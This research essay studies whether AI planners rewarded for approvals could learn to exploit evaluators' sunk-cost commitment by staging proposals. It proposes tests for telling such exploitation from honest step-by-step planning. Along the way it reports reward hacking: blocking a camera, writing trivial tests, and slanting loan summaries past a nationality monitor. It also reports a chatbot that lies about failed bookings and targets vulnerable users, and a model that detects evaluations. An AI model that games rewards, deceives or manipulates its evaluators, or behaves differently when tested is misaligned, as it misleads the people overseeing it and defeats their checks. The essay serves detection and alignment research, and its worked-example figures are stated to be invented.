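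The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The model was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera would then end the task. But the model earned a reward of 1 for each box, so it could score twice by blocking the camera first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for one version of this test and found hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. In the original experiments, hacking became more common as training took more steps of reward into account. When the model had to move more boxes to block the camera, training could include more steps before hacking appeared.

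Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train a model that already blocked the camera every time, and it unlearned the behavior. MONA therefore worked at least partly by changing the model's incentives, not only by steering it away from ever trying the hack.

The scorers in these tests were programs and fixed models that had not approved earlier steps, had spent no money and faced no cost for abandoning a plan. The tests show that ordinary training can produce a two-step strategy when an early step changes how much reward a later one earns. We can only infer that it would also produce a strategy that relies on an evaluator's past approvals or on the cost of turning back.

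### What decides a tie?

In the two-opening example, training on the immediate step favors neither the pilot nor the full conversion. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, discussed the same situation in the coding environment. He said that if easy and thorough tests earned the same reward, training would not push the model toward either, so the result would depend on the model's starting tendencies.

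Filan objected that trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write, so a model might well start with them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably prevented this by giving thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone, so MONA's success in that environment may have depended on that slight bias toward thorough tests.

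The same would apply to a planner. One-step training would favor the pilot if the evaluator were even slightly suspicious of steps that are hard to undo, and the full conversion if the evaluator found it more impressive.

### When approval depends on later results

A careful evaluator considers where a first step will lead, and doing so can bring back the original incentive. Suppose she scores each opening proposal by predicting how many approvals the project will eventually win. If her predictions are accurate, she gives the pilot 1.12 and the full conversion 1.36, so a planner trained only on her immediate score would learn to prefer the conversion.

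Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this problem with the loan applications. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. They still optimized only one step at a time, but the model soon learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy based its decisions on nationality.

They rank ways of judging a step by how much the judgment depends on results:

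- The overseer approves a step if it would help her finish the task herself. This is among the safest options, but it rules out plans she couldn't carry out.
- The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on. This allows more ambitious plans and remains fairly safe, because she has to understand why the step helps.
- The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice a hidden hint about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without telling her why.
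- She or the model completes the task in a simulator, and the result determines the approval.
- The real result determines the approval, which recreates ordinary training.

Lindner and Filan agreed that the danger arises when an evaluator correctly expects a good-looking result but doesn't see the bad way the model will get it. If she couldn't foresee the result, she wouldn't reward the steps that set it up, and if she saw how the model would get it, she would disapprove. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to make this mistake, and that a prediction market was more likely to.

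When proposals are staged, approvers may fairly often mistake lock-in for merit. An experienced manager can often predict that a project will get its second round of funding without asking whether the reason will be its merit or the expense of stopping it. If she treats that expected funding as a sign of quality, she also rewards projects that will be funded only because they are too expensive to stop.

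Heath replaced the ideal approval in the box-moving environment with judgments learned from examples. The best run produced no hacking, but the model behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most models failed to learn the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe after full training.

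### Selecting planners by their record

A developer could train a planner one step at a time and still end up with one that stages its proposals, because choosing between trained versions can reward the whole sequence of steps. Suppose a firm runs two versions, one that usually opens with pilots and one that usually opens with hard-to-undo steps, and keeps the version with more approvals. With the approval rates from the example, the second version would be ahead about 80% of the time after 20 projects each, and about 99% of the time after 100.

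*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this effect in a simple game. A learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that never cooperates averages −0.5. Learners trained only on the current round almost never cooperated, as intended.

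The researchers then ran many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, giving up immediate reward for more later. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but a planner would be making the same kind of trade if it accepted a slightly lower approval rate on its first proposal to make later approvals easier.

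Training on one step at a time didn't reliably prevent this even without selection. In three of five runs with another standard learning method, set to ignore all future reward, the learner still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues think the method credited current cooperation with a benefit that came from cooperating the round before, because the learner had usually done both.

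Moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, could largely remove the effect in these simple tests. The same measure didn't work well in a simulation of a news recommendation system. All of these were toy settings, and none involved proposals or approval.

### Copying human projects

Planners can also learn from examples, without any reward. Carroll and colleagues note that models trained to imitate human writing can pick up manipulative behavior from it. They also suggest that a recommendation system rewarded for engagement might exploit sunk costs by steering people into a long video series, because viewers who have already watched several hours feel they should finish. They don't report having observed this.

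Human project records would be a risky source of training examples because successful proposals tend to understate costs, as those for the transport projects did. A developer might naturally train a planner on these proposals, it seems, and most of their estimates would be too low. The planner could learn to give similarly low estimates without representing the later overruns. It would also see few examples of rejected proposals with honest estimates.

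Imitation could matter even if a developer later used MONA. When two opening proposals earn equal approval, the planner chooses between them according to its starting tendencies, which come mostly from the text it has imitated.

### Learning within a task

A capable planner may not need special training to stage its proposals. A language model has probably read about foot-in-the-door and low-ball techniques, as well as many accounts of projects that grew too expensive to cancel. If someone tells it to get a project approved, it could work out from this knowledge that a full conversion would make later refusals costly. MONA would remove the reward for learning this strategy but not the knowledge behind it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded.

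A planner with memory can also learn after training ends. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes AI agents that store highly rated interactions and retrieve similar ones to guide new decisions. A tactic that worked under particular conditions can then become a general habit. In a customer service simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The change appeared suddenly, between the 50th and 60th rounds, after one memorable success.

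Giving refunds is a single-step shortcut, so the simulation doesn't show an agent learning to stage its proposals. But a planner that keeps notes on which opening proposals led to later approvals has the information it would need to learn staging, and it could use those notes with the same evaluator the following week.

### Why a planner might not learn it

Real projects provide very little feedback. In the example, the hard-to-undo opening raises approval from 40% to 70%. Even with an effect that large, it would take about 80 projects with each opening for the difference in reward to stand out clearly from chance. If approval rose only to 45%, it would take about 2,600 projects with each opening, more than a planner working on factories or drug trials would ever see.

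Long projects also make it hard to tell which step deserves credit. *EIBench* (2026) notes that one final reward can't show which turn helped or hurt, but better methods are making this easier. *PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts that share a history but end differently, finds where they first diverge, and discourages the worse choice at that point. Its model succeeded 97.9% of the time on one standard benchmark, 2.7 percentage points more than the best alternative. Such a method could identify exploitative opening steps as well as useful ones.

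Developers can avoid the shortage of real projects by training the planner on thousands of short simulated ones. The planner would then learn whatever wins approval from the simulated evaluator. If that evaluator doesn't remember earlier requests and the simulation resets after every step, neither past approvals nor exit costs can help the planner win approval. Exit costs can help, even without that memory, if the simulation keeps the half-converted database from one request to the next.

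Limited exploration is another obstacle. Lindner told Filan that the language-model agents available when the team began its work often didn't try reasonable strategies, so training had little to build on. This has become less of a problem as agents have improved.

A higher reward doesn't guarantee that training will find the strategy that earns it, or keep that strategy once a model has tried it. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They tried this, and some used tiny differences in their opening bids to signal how much they could pay, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup, so the experiment is only weak evidence that multi-step strategies are hard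 to learn in general.

Evaluators may also penalize overruns. In the example, the hard-to-undo opening leads by 0.24 approvals per project, and the planner makes a follow-up request in 80% of projects. If the evaluator deducted more than 0.3 of an approval from each follow-up for going over budget, that lead would disappear. This could happen with steep increases, as it seemed to in the low-ball experiments. Training against such evaluators might teach a planner to keep its increases modest. But an overrun that appears after the last scored request does not lower the planner's score.

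Finally, honest plans may win approval just as often if most of the planner's projects are good. The pilot was the weaker opening in the example because the evaluator refused most of the requests that followed it, but a successful pilot gives her a strong reason to continue. Suppose she approves 95% of requests after a pilot that goes well and 5% after one that goes badly. If about 72% of the planner's projects are good, she approves 70% of the requests that follow pilots, and the hard-to-undo opening no longer has any advantage.

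That reassurance assumes that the planner opens every project the same way. If it can tell good projects from bad ones, it does best by running pilots for the good ones and making hard-to-undo commitments for the bad ones. When 39% of projects are good, always using pilots earns 1.12, always using commitments earns 1.36, and choosing between them earns about 1.44, if the evaluator still approves 70% of requests after a commitment. The pilots of a planner that chooses this way would nearly always succeed, so an evaluator who looked only at those pilots would have good reason to trust it.

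## What have experiments with AI planners and AI evaluators shown?

A full test of staging would need a planner that learns from approvals and an evaluator that has already approved earlier steps of the same plan. No published experiment seems to have combined the two. Some researchers have trained models to win good ratings or agreement from simulated people, and these models learned to use an early message to get a better response later. Others have tested whether models stick with failing projects. Their results range from no effect to an effect in almost every trial, and much of this variation seems to come from differences between the tasks.

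### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on the reactions of simulated users. Other models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

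Their best-known result comes from a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Users told it about a temptation, such as gambling or drugs. When only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Because the chatbot replied only once per conversation, this is evidence that a model can learn to pick targets, but not that it can learn to spread a plan over several steps.

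A second setting, with two turns, comes closer. A user asks the chatbot whether to try something risky for the first time, such as online bingo. After the first reply, another model estimates how likely the user now is to go ahead, and a random draw weighted by that estimate decides whether they do. The user rates both this reply and the next one. The researchers designed the setting so that users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. Training scored each conversation by its average rating over both turns, so it rewarded the first reply partly for ratings given after the user had acted. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms of the activity, and users went ahead much more often.

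This setting therefore gave the chatbot the same kind of incentive that could train a planner to propose its plans in small steps. But the users ended up pleased, with no half-finished project to pay for, and the chatbot never came back with a larger request. Williams and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic that harmful choices lead to better ratings. Some of the change may also have come from users liking an encouraging first reply, since their rating of that reply also counted.

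A variant of the therapy setting suggests how a model might use a first step to learn about its evaluator. Susceptible users and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who grade it, which makes it hard to exploit any one annotator's weaknesses. By contrast, a planner that reports to one manager for months would have even more information about its evaluator than the chatbot had about its users.

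The researchers also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In a third setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through. After filtering, it stopped lying but began to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering also worked poorly in the two-turn advice setting, where the behavior was subtler. By analogy, a planner trained with a filter that caught false cost estimates might learn to withhold a true one until late in the project.

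Similar behavior appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten turns didn't clearly increase the harm, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer sequences are safe.

### A persuader that learned to ask first

Training methods for long conversations have improved since then. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a larger one that had a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. The 120 test scenarios covered subjects such as healthcare, financial advice and workplace management. In each, the larger model could accept, reject, stay undecided, or accept on condition that one outside fact was confirmed.

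To reward individual messages as well as the final outcome, Liu and colleagues questioned a temporary copy of the larger model after each of its replies. They asked whether the persuader had understood the model's worries, whether the persuader was using suitable strategies, and whether the model was more open to the proposal than before. They scored each answer as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The persuader's reward for the turn was half the change in the average of the three scores. At the end, it also received one reward for the outcome and another for a judge's opinion of its strategy.

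The resulting persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of the scenarios. The best version trained without the per-turn rewards won 35.8%, and the best model without any of this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, won 25.8%. The improvement came from fewer conversations ending undecided (17.5%, down from 39.2%), not from fewer rejections. With 120 scenarios, chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap in acceptance between the two trained versions, though each was trained only once.

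The model's messages followed an order that nobody had told it to use. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question about the other side's concerns or constraints. These questions then became less common, while detailed plans and requests for a commitment rose to a peak in the middle of the conversation.

This order may reflect less foresight than it appears to. One of the three per-turn questions asked whether the persuader had understood the other side's worries, so asking about those worries could be rewarded almost immediately. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed a similar order with only a prompt. Capable models can evidently already arrange a conversation in stages, presumably because so much human writing describes how to do it.

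This is staging in that the early messages prepare for a later request, but it doesn't exploit any past investment. The larger model had committed no resources before it decided, so it could refuse the last request as easily as the first. The researchers had designed it to resist pressure, to become immune to arguments it had heard too often, and to lose trust faster than it gained it. None of these rules would hold it to its earlier statements. A salesperson does much the same thing by asking about a customer's needs before quoting a price, and this may benefit the customer.

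For staging, the training method matters more than the conversations. Real projects would give a planner few outcomes to learn from, but if its evaluator is an AI model whose probabilities the developer can read, every proposal can produce a reward, whether or not the project finishes. The tactics a planner learns might also work on other evaluators. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on 60 scenarios against two models it had never trained with, and it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time.

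### Planning proposals for the user's benefit

An assistant can plan a sequence of proposals without working against the user. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) addresses the problem that people can't easily judge a large change. For example, a complete rewrite of a program may be an improvement, but a programmer who can't check it will sensibly turn it down.

In their model, the probability that a user accepts a proposal is

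1 / (1 + exp(−*κ*(*V* − *ρd*²)))

where *V* is how much the user would gain, *d* is the size of the change, *ρ* is how hard the user finds large changes to evaluate, and *κ* is how closely the answer follows from the rest. In one of their test problems, the user's goal is six steps away and worth 9.5. With *ρ* at 0.3 and *κ* at 1, a proposal to jump straight there has a 21% chance of acceptance. A proposal to go halfway has a 69% chance, and a second proposal for the other half then has a 96% chance. Splitting the plan raises the chance of reaching the goal from 21% to about 67%, and the user is better off for it.

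The assistant starts without information about which goal the user prefers or how hard the user finds it to evaluate changes. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that plans two proposals ahead and accounts for the information a yes or a no would provide. When large changes were hard to evaluate, it got simulated users to their goal in 51.5% of trials, compared with 21.5% for a similar planner that planned only one proposal ahead. When large changes were easy to evaluate, planning further ahead brought no improvement.

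In a second problem, the planner could pursue one of two goals immediately or first propose a small step that would reveal which goal the user wanted. It proposed the small step first in every trial and succeeded in 81.5% of them. Another planner also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer. It never proposed the small step first and succeeded in 55.5% of trials.

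These small steps are a form of honest staging, because they yield information that the assistant uses for the user's benefit. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the user is always more likely to reject than accept the proposal from which the assistant would learn most about how hard the user finds it to evaluate changes. A planner rewarded for each approval would make such a proposal only if what it learned led to enough approvals later.

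This planner differs from an exploitative one mainly because the researchers score it only on what the final result is worth to the user and give it no credit for approvals. The simulated users also know what each proposal is worth to them, so only its size can keep them from approving it. If users overestimated a plan's value or knew only part of its cost, splitting a bad plan into small steps would help it win approval in the same way.

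### Models as investors

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether an AI evaluator, OpenAI's o4-mini, would defend its own earlier approvals. They used Staw's task, in which an executive funds one of two divisions and later divides another $20 million between them.

| Who made the first choice | Share given to that division after bad results | After good results |
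|---|---|---|
| The model | 23% | 72% |
| A predecessor | 26% | 71% |

After bad results, Staw's students gave most of the new money to their own first choice, while the model did the opposite. The model also treated its own failed choice slightly more harshly than a predecessor's, even though it had been told in the prompt that its job depended on good judgment.

In a second study, the model advised a vice president who wanted to put more money into the division he had already funded. It supported him in none of 500 trials after bad results, and in only 5.6% of trials after good results. The model may therefore have rejected plans to fund the same division again whatever the results, rather than resisted escalation in particular.

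The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision for three rounds. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals.

The second figure is hard to interpret. In all 500 trials, the first investment had gone badly. Barkett and colleagues didn't test pairs that had made no earlier investment, so we can't tell how often two equals would have favored that division anyway. The reported amounts are also inconsistent. The average share of money listed for each group is its escalation rate written as a decimal, and the two shares would average 0.73 overall, not the reported 0.487. The experiment is a good reason to test groups of AI evaluators before trusting them to correct one another, but it doesn't establish that equals nearly always escalate.

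In the last study, the model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. It gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The character's stock options depended on that division, so self-interest may explain some of the allocation. Few firms would give an AI evaluator such a biography, but some might well tell it to act as a project's "champion".

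### When the model always refuses

Two later experiments found little or no sunk-cost effect on models' decisions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B under twelve conditions. These varied whether the prompt named the bias, whether the scenario was a textbook one or newly invented, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Mentioning past spending made no difference in nine conditions, and in the other three it changed how often the model chose to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

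But the prompts included statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. The model followed these statements despite a mention of money already spent. Evaluators of real projects seldom get such clear information, and a planner whose goal was to continue the project would have no reason to supply it.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use instead of writing text. A firm might use such a model to approve routine proposals. The researchers gave it Arkes and Blumer's question about the unfinished plane and a rewritten version, with and without the earlier spending. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest, whereas most of the students in the original study had agreed to finish the plane.

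However, Jev gave investing a higher probability when there had been earlier spending. The probability rose from 1% to between 6% and 7% on the original question, and from 0% to just over 9% on the rewritten one.

This makes no difference to software that acts only on the model's most likely answer. It could matter to a firm that sends any proposal with more than a 5% chance of approval to a human reviewer. On average, only the half-finished projects would reach the reviewer. It could also matter in training. Suppose a developer used Liu and colleagues' per-turn reward with a single question, whether to invest. If an earlier step raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to 7%, the planner would receive a reward of 0.06 for that step, even though the evaluator's most likely answer was still "no".

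Some of the rise may be rational, as with the students, because the same money buys more when most of the work is already done. Jev's refusals on two sunk-cost questions also may not carry over to other situations. Imperatrice and colleagues report that it answered a famous probability puzzle correctly in all 500 responses, then got a reworded version wrong in all 500.

### Following a dead end

These investment tasks presented the decision in a few paragraphs, whereas Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied models partway through a task. The models answered questions about fictional people and organizations by searching a small collection of documents. Before a model began, the researchers filled its history with either ten searches that followed a trail leading nowhere or, for comparison, an equally long series of unrelated searches. The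 model then had twelve actions, and the researchers checked whether it ever switched to the trail that led to the answer.

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead-end history than after the unrelated one. The drop was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next, which found the right trail every time with no history, 87% of the time after unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead end. The ninth model, MiniMax M2.5, showed no drop. A stronger model wasn't necessarily safer, since the drop was 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 6.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

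It's unclear whether this is a sunk-cost effect. The ten searches didn't use up any of the model's twelve actions. The dead-end trail also supplied names that looked worth following up, while the unrelated searches didn't, so a model might continue because the trail seemed promising rather than because it was reluctant to waste earlier work.

Xiao and Yu also told the models that the same dead-end work was either their own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in switching. That counts against self-justification, the usual explanation for Staw's result. It also suggests that bringing in an evaluator that took no part in the earlier approvals may not help much if it is an AI model that receives the same notes. A planner that writes most of those notes could influence what the evaluator considers next, no matter who gave the earlier approvals.

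Another of their tests resembles checking a planner's estimate. The user suggested a wrong answer, said they weren't sure and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 43.5 points lower than with no suggestion, largely because its searches turned up documents against the suggestion much less often. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Telling models to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5.

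### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | What the model decided | How clear the better choice was | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, one model | How to divide research money | Open to judgment | Share given to a failed first choice | 23% |
| Barkett and colleagues, two equals | The same, after discussion | Open to judgment | Trials with escalation | 99.2%, with no comparison group |
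| Bose | Whether to continue a project | The prompt stated it | Change in the rate of continuing | 1.9 points at most |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | Whether to invest in a product | Fairly clear | Change in choices and in probabilities | None in choices, 5 to 9 points in probabilities |
| Xiao and Yu | Where to search next | The model had to find out | Drop in switching | 0 to 63.5 points |

Models working alone seem to handle past spending well when the prompt contains the relevant facts and asks for one decision. Among experiments with a proper comparison, the largest effect appeared when models had to discover for themselves that the earlier approach was failing. Reviewing a staged project is more like the second situation, because the evaluator has to decide what to investigate before it can decide whether to stop.

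This reading is tentative because it rests on a few experiments that used different models. In the search experiment, nine models did the same task and their results differed by more than 60 points, so the choice of model matters too. The measures also differ in sensitivity. If the researchers had recorded only Jev's choices, it would have looked unaffected.

Other reports are just as mixed. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and another in which the effect varied in strength and direction. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing such biases, cites Malberg and colleagues as finding that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs, even when expected value favors stopping.

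The result for pairs of equals may have more to do with agreement than with past spending. Bose also tested whether three models would go along with a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer. They almost never did, except when the prompt named the famous experiment behind the test, and then gpt-oss-120B went along 83% of the time. But dividing money between two divisions has no obvious answer, so one copy of a model may more readily accept whatever the other suggests first. A comparison group with no earlier investment would help test this explanation.

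### The missing combination

Neither line of research trained a planner on evaluators that had already invested in a plan. The trained persuaders dealt with simulated people who had invested nothing and could quit without losing anything. The models that did have earlier investments or failed work behind them were reading histories written by researchers, so no planner could learn which histories worked best. The closest experiments are the two-turn advice experiment on the planner's side, where the user acted between the chatbot's two replies and the chatbot benefited, and the search experiment on the evaluator's side.

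We can't fill the gap by combining the two sets of results. A planner might learn nothing because its evaluators refuse half-finished projects as firmly as Jev did, or it might find a weakness that no one had thought to test, as the therapy chatbot did when it singled out a few users.

A planner could also get a model with no sunk-cost bias to approve a plan it would otherwise have rejected, by hiding a cost until so much of the plan is done that finishing it is the right decision. None of the experiments on AI evaluators tested this case.

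## How could learned exploitation be told from honest step-by-step planning?

Suppose a firm's AI planner keeps winning approval for projects that end up costing far more than its first requests suggested. The planner may have learned to exploit the people who approve its plans, or it may be planning honestly in a line of work where costs emerge late and managers find it hard to stop a project.

To tell learned exploitation from honest step-by-step planning, the firm needs to know whether its evaluators approve more when a plan arrives in stages, and whether the planner's proposals have changed as a result. One can be true without the other, since an honest planner may work for managers who are reluctant to abandon a project, and a planner may learn to stage its proposals for reasons unrelated to its evaluators' biases. Nobody seems to have tested for either with a planner that submits staged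 proposals, so the results in the worked examples below are invented.

### A three-arm test of the evaluator

The evaluator test presents one plan to three groups of evaluators. The first group sees the whole plan, with its true cost, before any work begins. The second group took no part in the earlier approvals and sees the plan when only the last stage remains. The third group approved the earlier stages, then receives the same last request with the same documents as the second group.

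| Group | What they decide on | Approve (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at the start | The whole plan | 35% |
| Fresh evaluators | The last stage | 50% |
| Evaluators who approved earlier stages | The last stage | 62% |

The rise from 35% to 50% comes from changed facts. By the last stage there is less left to pay, stopping may carry an exit cost, and the finished work may have produced encouraging results. The rise from 50% to 62% comes from commitment, because the groups at 50% and 62% face the same prices and differ only in what they approved before. A firm that left out the fresh evaluators might attribute the whole 27-point rise to commitment.

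The 15 points may not be entirely due to rational judgment. In Olivola's experiments, people gave weight to money somebody else had spent, and a fresh evaluator could do the same. A fourth group could test this by evaluating the same remaining cost, benefits and cost of refusing, presented as a new plan with no history. If 46% of them approved, knowing about the earlier spending would account for 4 of the 15 points. Xiao and Yu similarly compared a dead-end search history with an equally long unrelated one.

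Changed facts can raise approval a lot without any exploitation. If a farmer's test well strikes water, for example, more people should approve the pumps. To find out how much of the 15 points comes from good news and how much from lock-in, the experimenter could give some new evaluators the same results but let them stop the plan without penalty.

A test needs about 265 evaluators in each of the two last-stage groups to detect a 12-point gap four times out of five. Getting that many is easy with AI evaluators but nearly impossible with the senior managers of one firm.

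### Only the people who say yes reach the last stage

A firm might try to save effort by using its existing records. But the people in those records who decided on a last stage after approving an earlier one may simply be people who tend to approve plans.

Suppose half of the managers are lenient and half are strict. Lenient managers approve 96% of first stages and 70% of last stages, while strict managers approve 24% and 30%. Fresh evaluators drawn equally from both groups approve the last stage 50% of the time. But 80% of the managers who approved the first stage are lenient, so those who approved it go on to approve the last stage 62% of the time. The entire 12-point gap comes from the larger share of lenient managers, because approving the first stage had no effect on any manager's later decision.

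To measure how approving the first stage affects approval of the last, an experimenter can choose at random which evaluators decide on the first stage. The executor then completes that stage whatever they decide, and everyone decides on the last stage, including those who refused the first. If 60% approve the first stage and approving it makes them 12 points likelier to approve the last, the average approval rate for the whole group rises by 7.2 points. Dividing 7.2 by 0.6 recovers the 12-point effect. Because the 7.2-point gap is smaller, the experiment needs more evaluators, about 750 per group.

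That division assumes that refusing the first stage doesn't affect a person's later answer, which is doubtful. Someone who said no may feel bound to keep saying no. A first stage so modest that nearly everyone approves it would probably be better, because few later answers could then be affected by an earlier refusal. The result would apply only to easy first steps, but we would expect an exploitative planner to choose those.

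Evaluators could instead choose between two first stages, as Staw's students chose between two divisions. Nobody could then drop out by refusing, but selection could still bias the result, since people may later favor the option they chose simply because they always thought it was better.

When the evaluator is an AI, a researcher can write the history it sees. Barkett and colleagues, and Xiao and Yu, told models that either they or somebody else had done the earlier work, which removes selection effects completely. But the model then reads about a decision instead of making one. A stronger test would let the model rule on an easy first stage, then show it its own record in half the trials and another reviewer's in the rest.

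### Has the planner adapted?

A weakness in the evaluator doesn't show how the planner came to write its proposals. To investigate that, a developer could train four copies of one planner from the same starting point. Two would face simulated evaluators who are more likely to approve a proposal if they have approved earlier ones, and two would face evaluators who judge only the current facts. Within each pair, training would reward one copy's early proposals for later approvals and reward the other copy only for the current step. Half-finished work would carry over between stages in all four cases.

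The table gives invented figures for the share of opening proposals that are hard to undo.

| Simulated evaluators | Training credits later approvals | Training rewards only the current step |
|---|---|---|
| Feel bound by earlier approvals | 70% | 30% |
| Judge only the current facts | 55% | 30% |

In these results, crediting later approvals adds 25 points when the evaluators have no bias, presumably because exit costs give them a reason not to refuse the second step. It adds 40 points when the evaluators are biased, so 15 of those points come from the planner adapting to their commitment bias. If all four figures were 70%, either the planner would have brought the habit from its earlier training, or hard-to-undo openings would be winning more approval on their own merits.

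Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in much the same way. They ran the coding experiment ten times and the loan experiment five times, with different random starts. A staging experiment would also need repeated runs, since a model can develop a habit by chance in a single run.

The 70% could still have an innocent explanation. Openings that are hard to undo may also be faster or cheaper, and training on the whole project may have taught the planner to prefer them for that reason. The developer can check by measuring what each finished or abandoned project was worth to the evaluator. If approvals rise while that value falls, efficiency isn't the explanation. Ordinary training produced this combination in MONA's coding environment.

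A firm that buys its planner can't retrain it, but it can edit the planner's inputs. It could make two versions of a real project file that differ only in whether the manager approved the last three stages or is new to the project, then have the planner write the next proposal for each.

In the loan experiment, only editing the applications in this way exposed the ordinarily trained model. A monitor checked the summaries for mentions of nationality and found almost none, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 under either training method.

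An honest planner would also write somewhat differently for a newcomer, for example by adding background. So the comparison should cover features that the manager's history gives little reason to change, such as the estimated cost of the work and how hard the next step is to undo. If the planner offers the committed manager a step that is harder to undo than the newcomer's and saves no time or money, that is harder to explain as honest planning.

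A planner might also behave well because it recognizes the test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Real files with a few changed lines should be harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios. A planner that can't yet do the job may also show no sign of staging. Heath's short training runs, for example, produced no hacking and very little competent work.

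### What to measure in the proposals

"Hard to undo" is only one of the signs the four-copy comparison could count. Each sign in the table below has an innocent explanation and a test that could rule that explanation out.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| First steps are small | The planner is unsure and wants a cheap trial | Change the size of request that triggers a review. Steps sized for learning shouldn't move with it |
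| Exit cost rises in the earliest stages | The work has to start there, as a building starts with foundations | Make a reversible first step available at the same price and speed, and see whether the planner takes it |
| Early steps yield little useful information | No cheap test exists | Have an independent planner try to design one |
| Cost estimates are too low | Only projects with low estimates won approval | Check the estimates for rejected projects as well |
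| Bad news comes once finishing has become worthwhile | Costs become clear only as the work proceeds | Change what the finished project is worth, and see whether the date of the news moves |

Information is the hardest of these to measure. Counting facts or pages doesn't work, because a first stage can produce a long report that changes nobody's decision. A better measure is how much the evaluator gains from learning something at a particular moment.

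The earlier plan is worth 100 and usually costs 90, but one time in ten it costs 150. Learning the true cost before spending anything is worth an average of 5 to the evaluator. If she learns it after spending 20, she can stop the bad plans and lose 20 on each instead of 50, so the information is worth 3. After she has spent 50, it is worth nothing. In general, it is worth 0.1 × (50 − *s*), where *s* is the amount she has spent, up to 50.

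The firm can use this to score the order of a plan's steps. A planner that schedules the test after 20 of spending loses two-fifths of the test's value. There could be a good reason for the delay, such as the test needing equipment bought with the first 20, and an independent planner could check that.

Low estimates among approved projects are hard to interpret because of the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described. A government can't build the railways it rejected to check their estimates, but a developer who trains a planner on simulated projects can easily run the rejected ones too. If the estimates for all proposals are right on average, selection explains the overruns. If they are too low for approved and rejected projects alike, the planner is either optimistic or has learned that low figures win approval.

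To tell learned exploitation from honest optimism, the developer could ask the planner twice for the most likely cost of the same project, once in a request for approval and once for a purpose where a low figure gains nothing, such as forecasting the firm's cash needs. Optimism should lower both estimates. If the planner gave 90 in the proposal and 130 in the cash forecast, optimism would be a poor explanation for the lower figure.

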